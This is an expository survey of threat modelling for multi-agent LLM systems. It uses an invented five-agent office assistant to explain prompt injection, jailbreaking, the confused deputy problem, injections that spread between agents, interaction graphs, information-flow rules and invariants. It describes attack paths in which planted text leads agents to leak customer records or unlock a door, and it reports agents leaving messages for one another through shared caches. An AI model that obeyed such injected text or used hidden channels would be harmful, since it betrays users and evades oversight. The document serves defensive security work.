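# Threat models for multi-agent LLM systems: prompt injection, context poisoning and the spread of adversarial influence between agents

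## Language-model agents, prompt injection and what a threat model contains

A threat model is a written account of what a system consists of, what it has to protect, who might attack it and how. Engineers have long written threat models for networks, operating systems and web applications. Systems that run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, need their own because an attacker can steer them with ordinary sentences, without stealing a password or finding a bug in the code. A few lines on a web page may be enough if the system later reads the page. Where several models pass messages to each other, those lines can also affect models that never read them.

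### An agent and its context

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the model can request but cannot carry out itself, such as fetching a page, searching a database or running a script. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This text, called the context, is the model's only input. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, messages, documents and earlier tool results together. The model then either requests another tool or answers, and the loop runs until the model answers or the harness stops it.

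The essay *What is an agent?* divides tools into read tools, which observe the world, and write tools, which change it. This division is useful for security because an attacker's text usually enters through a read tool and does its damage through a write tool. But a tool that fetches web pages can both let in the attacker's text and leak data, since the address it requests can contain that data.

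The model retains nothing between calls, so the context serves as its short-term memory. According to Willison, long-term memory is best built as extra tools that save notes and retrieve them later. He also deliberately left the words "set by a user" out of his definition, because in some products another model sets the goal. Such a product is a multi-agent system. Often one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) stress that such an orchestrator is adaptive, meaning that it picks the next agent based on what the previous ones returned, including error reports.

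### One harmless request

The example assistant is an invented office system with five agents. The orchestrator O talks to the user. The reader R opens web pages and mail. The records agent D can search private customer data. The coder C writes and runs code and can reach the internet. The writer W drafts text. R, D, C and W each exchange messages only with O.

An employee asks O to check a complaint about delivery charges that a customer, Halden Ltd, sent this morning, and to draft a reply. O's context holds its standing instructions and this request. O sends R a message to find the mail and look up the carrier's price list. R calls its mail tool and then its web tool, and the full text that each returns enters R's context. R sends O a summary of the complaint with the price table attached. O then requests Halden's contract and its last forty shipments from D, which returns them. O passes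 the shipments, the contract terms and the price table to C, which runs a short script and reports that Halden paid 212 euros too much. W receives the complaint and the figure and drafts an apology, which O shows to the employee.

The agents exchanged eight messages, and nothing went wrong. But C worked from a price table written by someone outside the company, and W from a stranger's complaint, although neither agent opened a web page or an email. The assistant is useful because its agents pass text along in this way.

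### Why prompt injection works

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published an experiment with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He told it to translate a text into French, but the text contained a sentence directing it to print a taunt instead, and it did. It printed the taunt again after he added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" and explained the risk it posed to products. Developers were joining their own instructions and strangers' text into a single string, so anyone who supplied part of that string could try to override the developers' instructions.

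Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types as a username into a database command, so a visitor can type a command there and the database will run it. The fix is to send the command and the username separately, so that the database never runs the username. Willison wanted the same separation in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with two such fields, and injections in the data field still worked on it. By April 2023 Willison had added that a real separation looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the existing architecture.

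David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the reason in the 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Unlike a database, where executing an instruction and storing a value are different operations, a language model has only one operation, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far. The developer's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's mail form one sequence.

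Developers use special tags to mark which parts of a model's input come from the system's developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to obey the first two and treat the third as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far these tags affect the model's internal states. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from those states. Because only the tag varied, the classifier could learn only from the differences the tags made. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and wrapped them in the tag for tool output. The style of the messages outweighed the tag in the four models they examined, with the classifier still putting the probability of user text at 76 to 88 percent and that of tool output at no more than 20 percent.

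Ye and colleagues also linked this misreading to behaviour. In 1,000 attempts, an agent had to summarise a web page in which they had hidden a command to upload a private file. Only the command's framing varied. The agent obeyed 2 percent of the time when the classifier scored the command as least like user text, and 70 percent when it scored the command as most like user text. The same link held among framings that all presented the text as coming from the user, which weakens the objection that a persuasive framing might work by some other route and merely happen to raise the classifier's score.

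Their four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding about model internals may not hold for the largest systems. Commercial models were also vulnerable, however. A plain injected command succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time against all but one of the models they tried, and 26 percent of the time against that one. Adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rates to between 56 and 70 percent. The failure of familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar ones will fail. In August 2026, Willison (2026) described a new variant in which an attacker gets instructions into one model's reasoning and then feeds that reasoning to another.

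It is still unclear whether this failure can be fixed. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. Ye and colleagues treat it as a flaw in how models represent roles, and leave open whether better training or design could produce a reliable boundary. A threat model for a current system should assume that no such boundary exists.

### Who writes the text, and who suffers

Goodside's experiment was a direct prompt injection, in which the user supplies the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the system will later retrieve, without interacting with the system directly. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page with the chat sidebar enabled. An attacker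 can also email instructions to any assistant that processes the inbox, without waiting for the user to visit a page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

Greshake and colleagues list one method that doesn't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection. An attacker's website secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes it all into a chatbot. The text arrives as user input, as in a direct injection, but the user is the victim. Recording who wrote each piece of text and which channel it came through is therefore safer than relying on the label "direct" or "indirect".

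Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though many people use the terms interchangeably. Willison (2024) objected to this in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines prompt injection as an attack that works by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters in the model itself. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. An employee who coaxes W into writing something its maker trained it to refuse is jailbreaking W, so the user is the attacker. If a stranger's email makes the example assistant send out Halden's records, that is prompt injection, and the user is a victim who made an ordinary request.

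Not everyone keeps to this usage. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's article, two standard catalogues of attacks (OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS) file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The two also overlap, since a user who imitates the developer's instructions to get past a safety rule is doing both. The difference still matters for the example assistant. Forwarding files is often legitimate work, so a model that reliably refuses to write malware may still forward a customer file when an email tells it to.

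### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in the company's directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite a file that the customer had no right to change.

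Hardy traced the fault to the compiler holding permissions from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Checking file names did not help, since customers sometimes had good reasons to write to unusual places. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use its own for the statistics, so the two could not get mixed up.

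D is in the same position as the compiler. It searches customer records at O's request, using authority the company gave it, and that request may be based partly on the employee's wishes and partly on a stranger's mail. Naming a record in a message doesn't prove that anyone has the right to see it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because developers can fix the classical fault but can only make a model's confusion rarer and limit the damage.

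A threat model needs updating when an agent's permissions change. Hardy observed that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the permission. Similarly, R is a modest risk while it can only read, but a much larger one once it has a tool for sending mail, even if its instructions stay the same.

### What several agents add

Splitting the work among agents seems to offer protection. R reads text from strangers but holds no secrets, D holds the secrets but has no contact with strangers, and only C can run code that sends data out. A single agent with all three abilities would be more dangerous.

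Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested how well the division protects a simulated application similar to the example assistant. They planted a prompt in a document that only the first agent read. The prompt copied itself into each agent's output, and could get a second agent to fetch personal data and a third to write code that sent it away. The shielded agents had no direct contact with the attacker, but the attack reached them in messages from other agents. Triedman and colleagues describe this effect as laundering, since the adversary's request reaches the orchestrator as the trusted output of a trusted agent. Their attacks, which exploit the way an orchestrator reacts to reports, worked even where the individual agents resisted injection, so testing each agent alone is not enough to show that the system is secure.

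*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes three weaknesses that single-agent systems do not have. Messages between agents bypass filters at the system's edge. An agent can use a tool it lacks by going through another agent that has it. A compromised agent can also mislead the orchestrator above it, because the orchestrator accepts its reports as true. In the paper's six-agent test system, text that came in through tools made an agent overstep its role in 43 percent of attempts, compared with 31 percent for messages between agents and 19 percent for text typed by a user. Each figure is the highest rate among three models, all from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date. Their ranking is more informative, since a defence that checks only what users type would have guarded the channel where attacks succeeded least often.

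### The four parts of a threat model

The first part of a threat model describes the agents, their tools, the stores they share and the channels between them. It shows where text can go, and whatever it omits stays unprotected. If the example assistant's mail tool also opens attachments, but the description mentions only the body of the mail, nobody will test the attachments.

The next part of the threat model is the security objectives, the conditions that must hold even during an attack. One objective for the example assistant might be that no customer's data leaves the company except to that customer. Published threat models often fold the objectives into the attacker's aims. Paul and Nandy, for instance, set out a system model, an attacker model and a list of attack vectors, and define the attacker's goal as getting an agent to act outside its intended scope. Writing the objectives down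 separately is useful because a tester has to know what counts as a failure. If a hostile email makes W draft a rude letter to Halden, that would breach some objectives but not the one above.

The attacker's part of a threat model states what the adversary can do and wants to achieve. Triedman and colleagues assume that the agents are benign and that the attacker controls only content the system may read, such as a web page or a file. These assumptions keep the work manageable but limit its conclusions. A system that withstands malicious email from strangers may still be compromised by an employee who edits D's instructions.

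The last part of the threat model is the attack paths, the routes from a place where the attacker can put text to an action that breaks an objective. Defenders use them to decide where to test and intervene. In the example assistant, one path runs from an email to R, through O to D, back to O with customer records, then to C and out to the internet. Cutting C's internet access would close this path, even if a model along the way mistook the email for an instruction.

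## Drawing the system as a graph

With five agents, a careful reader can trace the path from the hostile email to the stolen customer records by hand. This gets harder as the number of agents grows and they share tools, files and notes, so engineers draw an interaction graph. Its nodes are the agents, tools and data stores, and its edges are arrows showing every way text can pass from one node to another. An attack path is a series of these arrows, which a program can search for. *AgentLens* (2026) treats a security audit as a search for paths from the nodes where outside text enters to the operations that can do harm.

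### From a list of parts to a graph

Drawing the graph starts with a list of every agent, every tool and every place where text is stored between steps, such as a database, folder or memory. The list also includes the user and outsiders whose emails and web pages the agents read. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) writes such a list as statements that a program can use to find attack paths. These statements record which agents take the user's input, produce the final output or interact with the internet, which tools each agent has, and which agents pass text directly to each other. A separate type of statement covers text that one agent leaves for another in a shared resource, a channel that is easy to overlook.

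The next step is to add the edges, each pointing in the direction the text travels. Most tools need two, because the agent sends arguments and reads a result. *MESA* (Li, Domico et al., 2026) distinguishes the communications that a system's configuration permits from those that agents use in a particular task. It ranks channels by the edges in use, to find the ones that normal work depends on. A threat model should start from the permitted edges, because an attack can make an orchestrator call an agent that the ordinary task never needs.

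Each edge then gets a label listing everyone who can write the text it carries, not just the agent that sends it. R quotes from mail and web pages, so the edge from R to O can carry text by anyone who can send a mail or publish a page. O repeats what R reports, so the labels on the edges from O to D, C and W must include the same people. Paul and Nandy define each agent's "trust boundary" more narrowly, as a list of the agents that may send it messages. D looks well protected by that definition because only O may write to it, but the list does not show that O may be repeating a stranger's words.

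Each node has labels that describe what it can do. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label a tool by whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. They also label its results by whether they are personal and whether they come from a trusted or an unfiltered source. R's web tool reads external pages and returns unfiltered text. C's code tool performs a highly sensitive operation, executing code.

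The last step is to mark the trust boundaries, the lines across which an agent should not believe or obey text without a check. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) places one wherever content, authority or state moves between parts with different privileges or trust assumptions. Its list includes the steps from outside content into a context, from memory into a new session, from one agent to another, and from a public registry of components to the developer who installs them. In the example assistant, boundaries belong where mail and web pages enter R and where downloads enter C. The edges from O to D and from O to C also need boundaries, because a request that crosses them gains access to private data or the ability to run code.

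### The example assistant as a matrix

The usual notation for a graph is G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of directed edges. An edge (R, O) in E means that R can send text to O. An adjacency matrix is a grid that holds the same information, with a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere. In the matrix below, each row is a sender and each column is a receiver.

| From \ To | O | R | D | C | W |
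|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Papers differ on this convention. *MOC* (2026) puts the sender in the row, whereas *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the receiver there. Mixing up the two reverses every arrow. The mistake would go unnoticed in the example assistant, where all channels run both ways, but in a one-way chain it would make the last agent look like the first.

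If a path may visit each node only once, the only path from R to C is R → O → C, and the only path from R to D is R → O → D. Both take two hops and pass through O, so a check at O covers everything R can send to another agent.

The theft described earlier is not on this list, because R → O → D → O → C passes through O twice. A route that may repeat nodes is called a walk, and the nth power of the matrix counts the walks of n steps. The second power has a 1 in row R, column C. The fourth power has a 4 there, since O can write to any of the four other agents and get a reply before it writes to C. Only the walk through D picks up customer records. A search for attack paths therefore has to allow repeated nodes, or it will miss the most damaging route in this system.

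The matrix covers only the agents, so the full graph also needs edges to and from the outside. Edges from mail and web pages lead into R. C has edges both to and from the internet, because its code can download text. C is therefore both an entry point and a place where data can leave, and hostile text in a download reaches it without passing through R or O.

### Adding a shared store

In the variant with the notes store M, all five agents read and write the same notes. M adds a row and a column to the matrix, and every new entry is 1 except the one from M to itself. The number of paths without repeated nodes rises from one to eight, both from R to C and from R to D.

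| From R to C | From R to D |
|---|---|
| R → O → C | R → O → D |
| R → M → C | R → M → D |
| R → O → M → C | R → O → M → D |
| R → M → O → C | R → M → O → D |
| R → O → D → M → C | R → O → C → M → D |
| R → O → W → M → C | R → O → W → M → D |
| R → M → D → O → C | R → M → C → O → D |
| R → M → W → O → C | R → M → W → O → D |

If O is deleted from the graph, the other four agents are connected only through M. Each can still reach each of the others in two hops, so a check at O does not cover everything R can send to C or D. R may also write a note to M today that C reads next week. Truong-Le and colleagues describe this delay between planting text and its taking effect as a recurring property of attacks on agents. The graph therefore has to cover a longer period than a single request.

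The paths a memory store adds to the graph depend on which agents share it. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes private memory, shared memory, and a hybrid in which agents keep their own experiences private but share procedures and team statistics. With private memory, knowledge passes between agents only in explicit messages. If M consisted of five private stores, it would add no path from R to C.

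A shared store can carry information between agents even when nobody has described it as a channel and each agent treats it as private. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store, which the instructions described to each agent as its own scratch space. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, and no prompt mentioned other agents. When the store was shared, both submitted the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. When the stores were private but the interface was the same, they never did. None of the agents was adversarial, so these figures don't measure how well attacks would work.

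One sentence in a prompt can determine whether agents use the channel, and therefore whether a graph based on observed traffic includes this edge. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which one model's agents read each other's entries fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The entries also did not name their author. In one run, two agents saved different results under the same name, and one of them read back the other's number. It recognised the number as wrong, but an agent reading a plausible note in M might have no way to tell that it came from R.

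### Common arrangements

The example assistant is a hub-and-spoke graph with O as the hub. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. Round robin repeats a fixed order, so the last agent's output goes back to the first and the chain becomes a ring. In a complete graph, every agent can write to every other agent. The broadcast systems that Ji and colleagues describe have the same effect. The arrangements compare as follows for n agents.

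| Arrangement | Directed edges | Edges with five agents | Most hops between two of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | n − 1 | 4 | 4, forwards only |
| Ring (round robin) | n | 5 | 4 |
| Hub and spoke | 2(n − 1) | 8 | 2 |
| Complete graph | n(n − 1) | 20 | 1 |

Some hubs also keep a task ledger, a record of the plan and progress so far, as Magentic-One does in the AutoGen framework. A ledger that only the orchestrator reads and writes creates no new route between the other agents, but a false entry can influence which agent the orchestrator chooses at each later step until someone corrects it. If the other agents can also write to the ledger, it works like M.

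It is safest to draw the edges from the text that the framework actually assembles for each agent, because the name of an arrangement does not reliably indicate them. Triedman and colleagues note that in each arrangement they studied (round robin, hub, and hub with ledger), every agent sees part of the history of the others' reasoning and actions. If C's context contained R's history, there would be an edge from R to C, even if the developer's diagram showed only a hub.

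### Data and metadata

Triedman and colleagues also separate two kinds of text that agents exchange. Data is the content itself, such as R's summary of Halden's complaint. Metadata guides the work and includes status reports, error messages and progress updates. If R reports that it could not open an attachment and that someone should convert it first, O may call C, an agent the task would not otherwise have needed at that point.

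An attacker can put a fake error message in a file, and R may read it and report a failure that never happened. A filter that looks for suspicious content in R's summaries could let such a report through, since reporting failures is part of R's job. Summaries and failure reports both travel from R to O, and the matrix records them with the same 1. It is better to draw a separate, parallel edge for each and ask who can write to it. *AgentLens* makes a similar division, with separate edges for calls, data flow and control flow.

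### What published models can express

Researchers have drawn these graphs for different purposes, and an attack that appears in one may not appear in another. Triedman and colleagues draw agents as nodes, joined by their connections, and add an action trace, which lists the agents' actions in order and the documents they touch. They define an attack as a document after which the attacker has chosen every remaining action in the trace. This covers an email that makes O call C to run hostile code, but not a web page with a false carrier price, because O would still call the usual agents in the usual order and Halden would get the wrong refund. Documents appear in the trace but are not nodes, so the graph has no edge for a folder that two agents share.

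Zhou and colleagues describe each agent by its base model, role, memory and plug-ins, so they can show that an attacker has poisoned D's memory or one of R's tools. They distinguish attack agents, which the attacker controls from the start, from infected agents, which were harmless until another agent misled them. But each memory belongs to one agent, so M has no node of its own and the path R → M → C is missing from the graph.

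*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds time to the graph by drawing each agent once per round. Each node holds the agent's response in that round, the messages it received, its memory contents and its tool results. Edges run from each node to the same agent in the next round and to any agent that used its message. If D sent Halden's records before R opened the email, this graph shows that the email could not have influenced that step, even though the ordinary graph contains R → O → D. Drawing the graph requires a record of an actual run, and five agents over twenty rounds make a hundred nodes. A note that R left in M would appear among C's memory contents, but neither kind of edge would connect it to R.

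The graph in *SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) has only agents as nodes, although it is meant to cover attacks through malicious documents and compromised tools. It therefore omits the first hop, from the document to an agent. Ji and colleagues also include users, tools and retrieval databases, and derive attacks from each type of edge in turn. An edge into an agent allows direct injection if it comes from a user, indirect injection if it comes from a tool, and poisoned retrieval if it comes from a database. Edges between agents allow confused deputy attacks, and edges from an agent to a tool allow unauthorised actions by an agent that nobody has vetted.

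That procedure is the most useful of these for a new threat model, because it turns the search for attacks into a checklist. Yan and colleagues' graph is better suited to reconstructing an attack afterwards. Both still require the analyst to decide what counts as an edge. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) examines systems in which agents pass on internal model states instead of written messages, so a graph with edges only for text would leave out the main channel. In such systems, an edge should represent anything that affects the receiver's next step.

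### Edges that people forget

An edge missing from the graph tends to show up later as behaviour that the known messages cannot explain. For instance, if the graph leaves out error messages, testers will plant hostile text only in the material R summarises. After a real attack through an error message, investigators may find that O called C although R's summaries contained no instruction to do so.

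Drawings also often leave out the influence of tool descriptions. A model reads a short description of each tool before it chooses one, and the tool's supplier usually writes it. According to Truong-Le and colleagues, deceptive descriptions can bias which tool the agent chooses and which arguments it passes, so the drawing needs an edge from the supplier to the agent. Without that edge, the drawing would not show how D might send customer names to the wrong service while every message in its log looked harmless. Ji and colleagues assume that all tools come from a trusted source, so their list of attacks omits this one, and a company that installs tools from strangers has to add it.

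Shared files are a risk because agents can open files that the task didn't mention. In one experiment, Triedman and colleagues asked a system to describe a harmless file in the same directory as several attack files. After finishing the task, the system looked through the directory, found a malicious file and ran it. A graph based on the request would have shown only the harmless file, even though the agents could read all of them. Caches belong on the list for the same reason. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that in July 2026 agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared package cache to leave messages for one another.

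A graph drawn before a system runs omits any agents the system creates while running. Ji and colleagues found this problem in IsolateGPT, a design that confines each tool to a separate compartment under a central hub. For tasks with several steps, the hub starts an extra, unnamed agent without detailed permission checks. In their test, a homeowner asked the system to read a message and then give a new guest access. Instructions in the retrieved text entered the unnamed agent's context, and the agent opened the front door without triggering a warning. The graph can include one node to represent any agents the hub may create, labelled with every tool they could receive and any memory they could inherit.

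The last gap is between requests. Ji and colleagues point out that a monitor may clear its graph after each request while the agents keep their contexts. An instruction in a search result could then lead an agent to grant access on the next request, and the new graph would have no edge leading back to the search. Their system clears both the graph and the contexts. When it restores an earlier entry, it also restores the edges that show where the entry came from.

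## Stating what the system must protect

For a company that runs the example assistant, the aim of keeping customers' data safe is too vague to test, because it doesn't settle whether W may quote Halden's discount in a letter to Halden, or whether C may send a table of shipments to an outside currency-conversion service. A security objective settles such cases in advance by naming the data or action to protect, the edges of the graph where a breach would show, and the event that counts as a breach.

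### Five objectives for the example assistant

Confidentiality and integrity, two of the usual security objectives, are much older than language models. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing agents that keep information between requests, traces them to the Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules. Bell–LaPadula protects confidentiality by preventing secret data from flowing to anyone without permission to receive it. Biba protects integrity by preventing untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input. For agents, it helps to treat the integrity of the answer and the integrity of actions as separate objectives, because an attacker can falsify the answer without changing what any agent does.

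| Kind | Objective | A first test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Nothing that D returned leaves through C's internet connection or in a web address that R requests, and a draft contains no customer's data except its addressee's. | Plant a unique code in Halden's records and search everything that goes out for it. |
| Integrity of the answer | The refund in a draft follows from D's records and the price list on the carrier's own site, whatever else the mail and web pages contain. | Reword the complaint and compare the refunds. |
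| Integrity of control | Text from outside never decides which agent O calls, which records D searches or what code C runs. | Change the mail and web pages and compare the calls and scripts. |
| Availability | The employee gets a draft or a notice of failure within ten minutes and after at most 30 messages between agents. | Send hostile mail and count. |
| Traceability | For every outgoing request and every figure in a draft, the log shows which texts the responsible agent had read and who could have written them. | Pick a figure and trace it from the log alone. |

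Stating the objectives precisely exposes problems in the design before any attack. The design fails the control objective even for the harmless request about Halden, because C reads the carrier's price table before writing its script. The company could convert every price table to a fixed format and have C write the script without seeing the contents, or it could accept a weaker objective. In the variant with the notes store M, traceability fails if the notes don't record their authors.

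The availability objective limits messages as well as time because an attacker may only want to run up costs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) lists extra turns and needless use of expensive tools among the possible goals of an attack. The system also meets the objective if it reports that it failed, since otherwise every blocked attack would count as a breach.

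### A bound on the probability of an unsafe output

Objectives can take several mathematical forms, and the form determines whether anyone can prove that an objective holds. Jamshidi writes r* for a system's final response and U for the set of unsafe responses, which includes hallucinations, overridden instructions and leaked data. The attacker tries to maximise P(r* ∈ U), the probability that the response is unsafe. The defender's matching objective is P(r* ∈ U) ≤ ε, for a small ε such as 0.01.

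Testers can estimate this probability but not prove the bound. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the testers can be 95 percent confident that attacks of that kind succeed at most about 1 percent of the time. That figure does not apply to an attacker who studies the failures and adapts. Jamshidi's reported risk of about 0.30 is not an estimate in this sense, because it comes from values that he assigned to each category of threat. The formula also covers only the final response. If C sent Halden's records to a stranger and W then wrote a polite apology, r* would still count as safe.

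*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more concrete measure, the leak rate. The researchers gave one agent a document with invented personal details and had another agent try to extract them in up to ten rounds of messages. The leak rate is the share of those details that the attacker recovered. In pilot runs, models often refused when the prompt openly told them to steal personal data, so the researchers used a prompt that presented the questions as necessary for the task. The same system would probably have looked safer with the first prompt, so a leak rate describes a system under a particular attack. It also gives every detail equal weight, so leaking a country counts as much as leaking an identity number.

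### Information flow and noninterference

Access control determines whether an agent may have some data, but not what it may do with the data afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. An access rule has to let the agent have the key, but the owner wants the key to go only to that server, which requires an information-flow rule.

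Such rules use labels that stay attached to the data. In the scheme of Costa and colleagues, a label can list who is allowed to read a piece of data and who might have written it. When an agent combines two pieces, the result's label lists only the readers allowed to see both, but every writer who might have contributed to either. Suppose staff and Halden are allowed to read Halden's contract, and staff and another customer, Morrow, are allowed to read Morrow's. A draft based on both may then go only to staff.

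Costa and colleagues' system checks two rules before a tool call. A consequential action must be based on trusted input, and data may be sent over a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to see the data. The second rule limits what an injected instruction can leak, although it does not prevent prompt injection.

The strictest information-flow rule is noninterference, which requires that if the inputs to two runs differ only in data an observer may not see, the observer sees the same outputs in both. For the example assistant, replacing Halden's contract with a different one must not change anything that R and C send out. The definition also covers integrity. If two runs differ only in the text of outside mail, O must make the same calls in both.

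Because language models can answer the same input differently each time, the comparison has to be between probabilities. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, define noninterference for programs that call a model, with one exception: secret data may affect whether a run finishes. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities that the two runs end with the visible output x. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the chance that the run never finishes. The two runs are compatible if there is a function ω such that, for every x,

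μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x), with Σ ω(x) ≤ 1.

Suppose C sends request A with probability 0.9 under Halden's real contract and 0.8 under the substitute, and the run otherwise never finishes. Setting ω(A) = 0.9 meets the conditions, so the rule holds. If C instead sends A with probability 0.9 under one contract and request B with probability 0.9 under the other, ω would have to add up to at least 1.8, so the rule fails. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the leak that the exception allows. Half the sum of the differences |μ(x) − ν(x)| is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the first example, half the sum is 0.05 and the average probability is 0.15.

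The exception is tolerable only if an attacker cannot use it repeatedly. CaMeL, a defence that tracks labels while it runs a model's plan, had a retry loop outside its label tracking. Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could make each attempt succeed or fail depending on one bit of a secret, and recover the whole secret over many retries. If O may call C again after every error, the threat model should limit the number of retries.

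### What noninterference costs

Noninterference also rules out leaks in which no record leaves the company. For example, C might open one web page if Halden's contract is worth more than a million euros and another if it is not, so anyone watching both pages could tell whether it is. Costa and colleagues settle for a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the choice of calls. They consider noninterference too restrictive because it effectively bans any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may have read a secret.

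In the example assistant, this ban would start when D first answers O. The request about Halden could still go ahead, since R does its work before D is involved. C would have to run its script offline, though, and O could not ask R to find the price list of a carrier named only in Halden's contract, because the search would reveal the carrier.

Protecting integrity has a similar drawback. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how hard it is to decide which parts of a model's context should have separate labels. The cautious solution is to treat everything O writes as untrusted once O has read R's summary. According to *APPA* (2026), which proposes ways for blocked agents to recover, labels that can only become stricter leave agents unable to continue.

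The loss in completed tasks can be large. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Without an attack, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 of 48 with them on. The runs covered only 16 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Their own agent completed 36 of 48 with enforcement always on, perhaps partly because it could relabel some untrusted data as trusted. When they withdrew this permission in tests with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed runs fell from 36 to 30.

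Exceptions of this kind can be narrow. If R may tell O only which of eight categories a complaint belongs to, the complaint's author can influence O by at most three bits. Garby and colleagues prove that relabelling data as trusted cannot weaken the protection of secrets. Another way to reduce the burden of restrictions is to apply them later. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) restricts an agent's tools only after the agent has read untrusted data, whereas an older design gave no tools to agents that handle such data.

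Noninterference can be proved, unlike a bound on probability. The proof by Garby and colleagues covers every program in their language, and a computer has checked it. It holds even if the model fails to resist an injection, provided that the labels are correct and all data stays where the software can track it. The proof would not cover text that agents exchanged through a shared cache outside the tracked system.

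### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. For the example assistant, one invariant is that C never has customer records in its context while its internet connection is open. To prove it, an engineer shows that the condition holds at the start and that no permitted step can break it. The harness could close the connection before giving C any records and reopen it only after deleting C's context and working files. The proof is about the harness, an ordinary program, so it holds whatever the model outputs.

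Invariants are also easier to check than noninterference, because the log of a single run can show that an invariant was violated, whereas noninterference is a claim about pairs of runs. But an invariant covers only what its author thought of. The invariant above would still hold if R put a customer's name in a web address.

### When one agent creates another

OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, can create child agents while it works. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) use invariants to examine what these agents receive from their parents. They assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent, for instance by prompt injection, and study how the harm can spread from there.

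Their model arranges the agents in a tree. The main agent is the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. An agent's role determines which tools and services it may use, and its capabilities include creating, stopping or instructing other agents. A task-oriented child does one piece of work and returns the result, while a session-based child keeps a conversation going over many turns. A child inherits all of its parent's memory, a part that the parent selects, or none of it. Three invariants should hold:

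- **Termination:** agent a may stop agent b only if a has the capability to stop agents and is either b's parent or the main agent.
- **Memory isolation:** the memory m(b) of a child b stays within its parent's memory m(a) under full inheritance, stays within the selected part under partial inheritance, and is empty if the child inherits nothing.
- **Resource access:** Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is b's role and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of tools and services for that role.

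The second rule has to apply to what a child receives when it is created. If the rule had to hold in every state, a child that inherited nothing would violate it as soon as it opened its first document.

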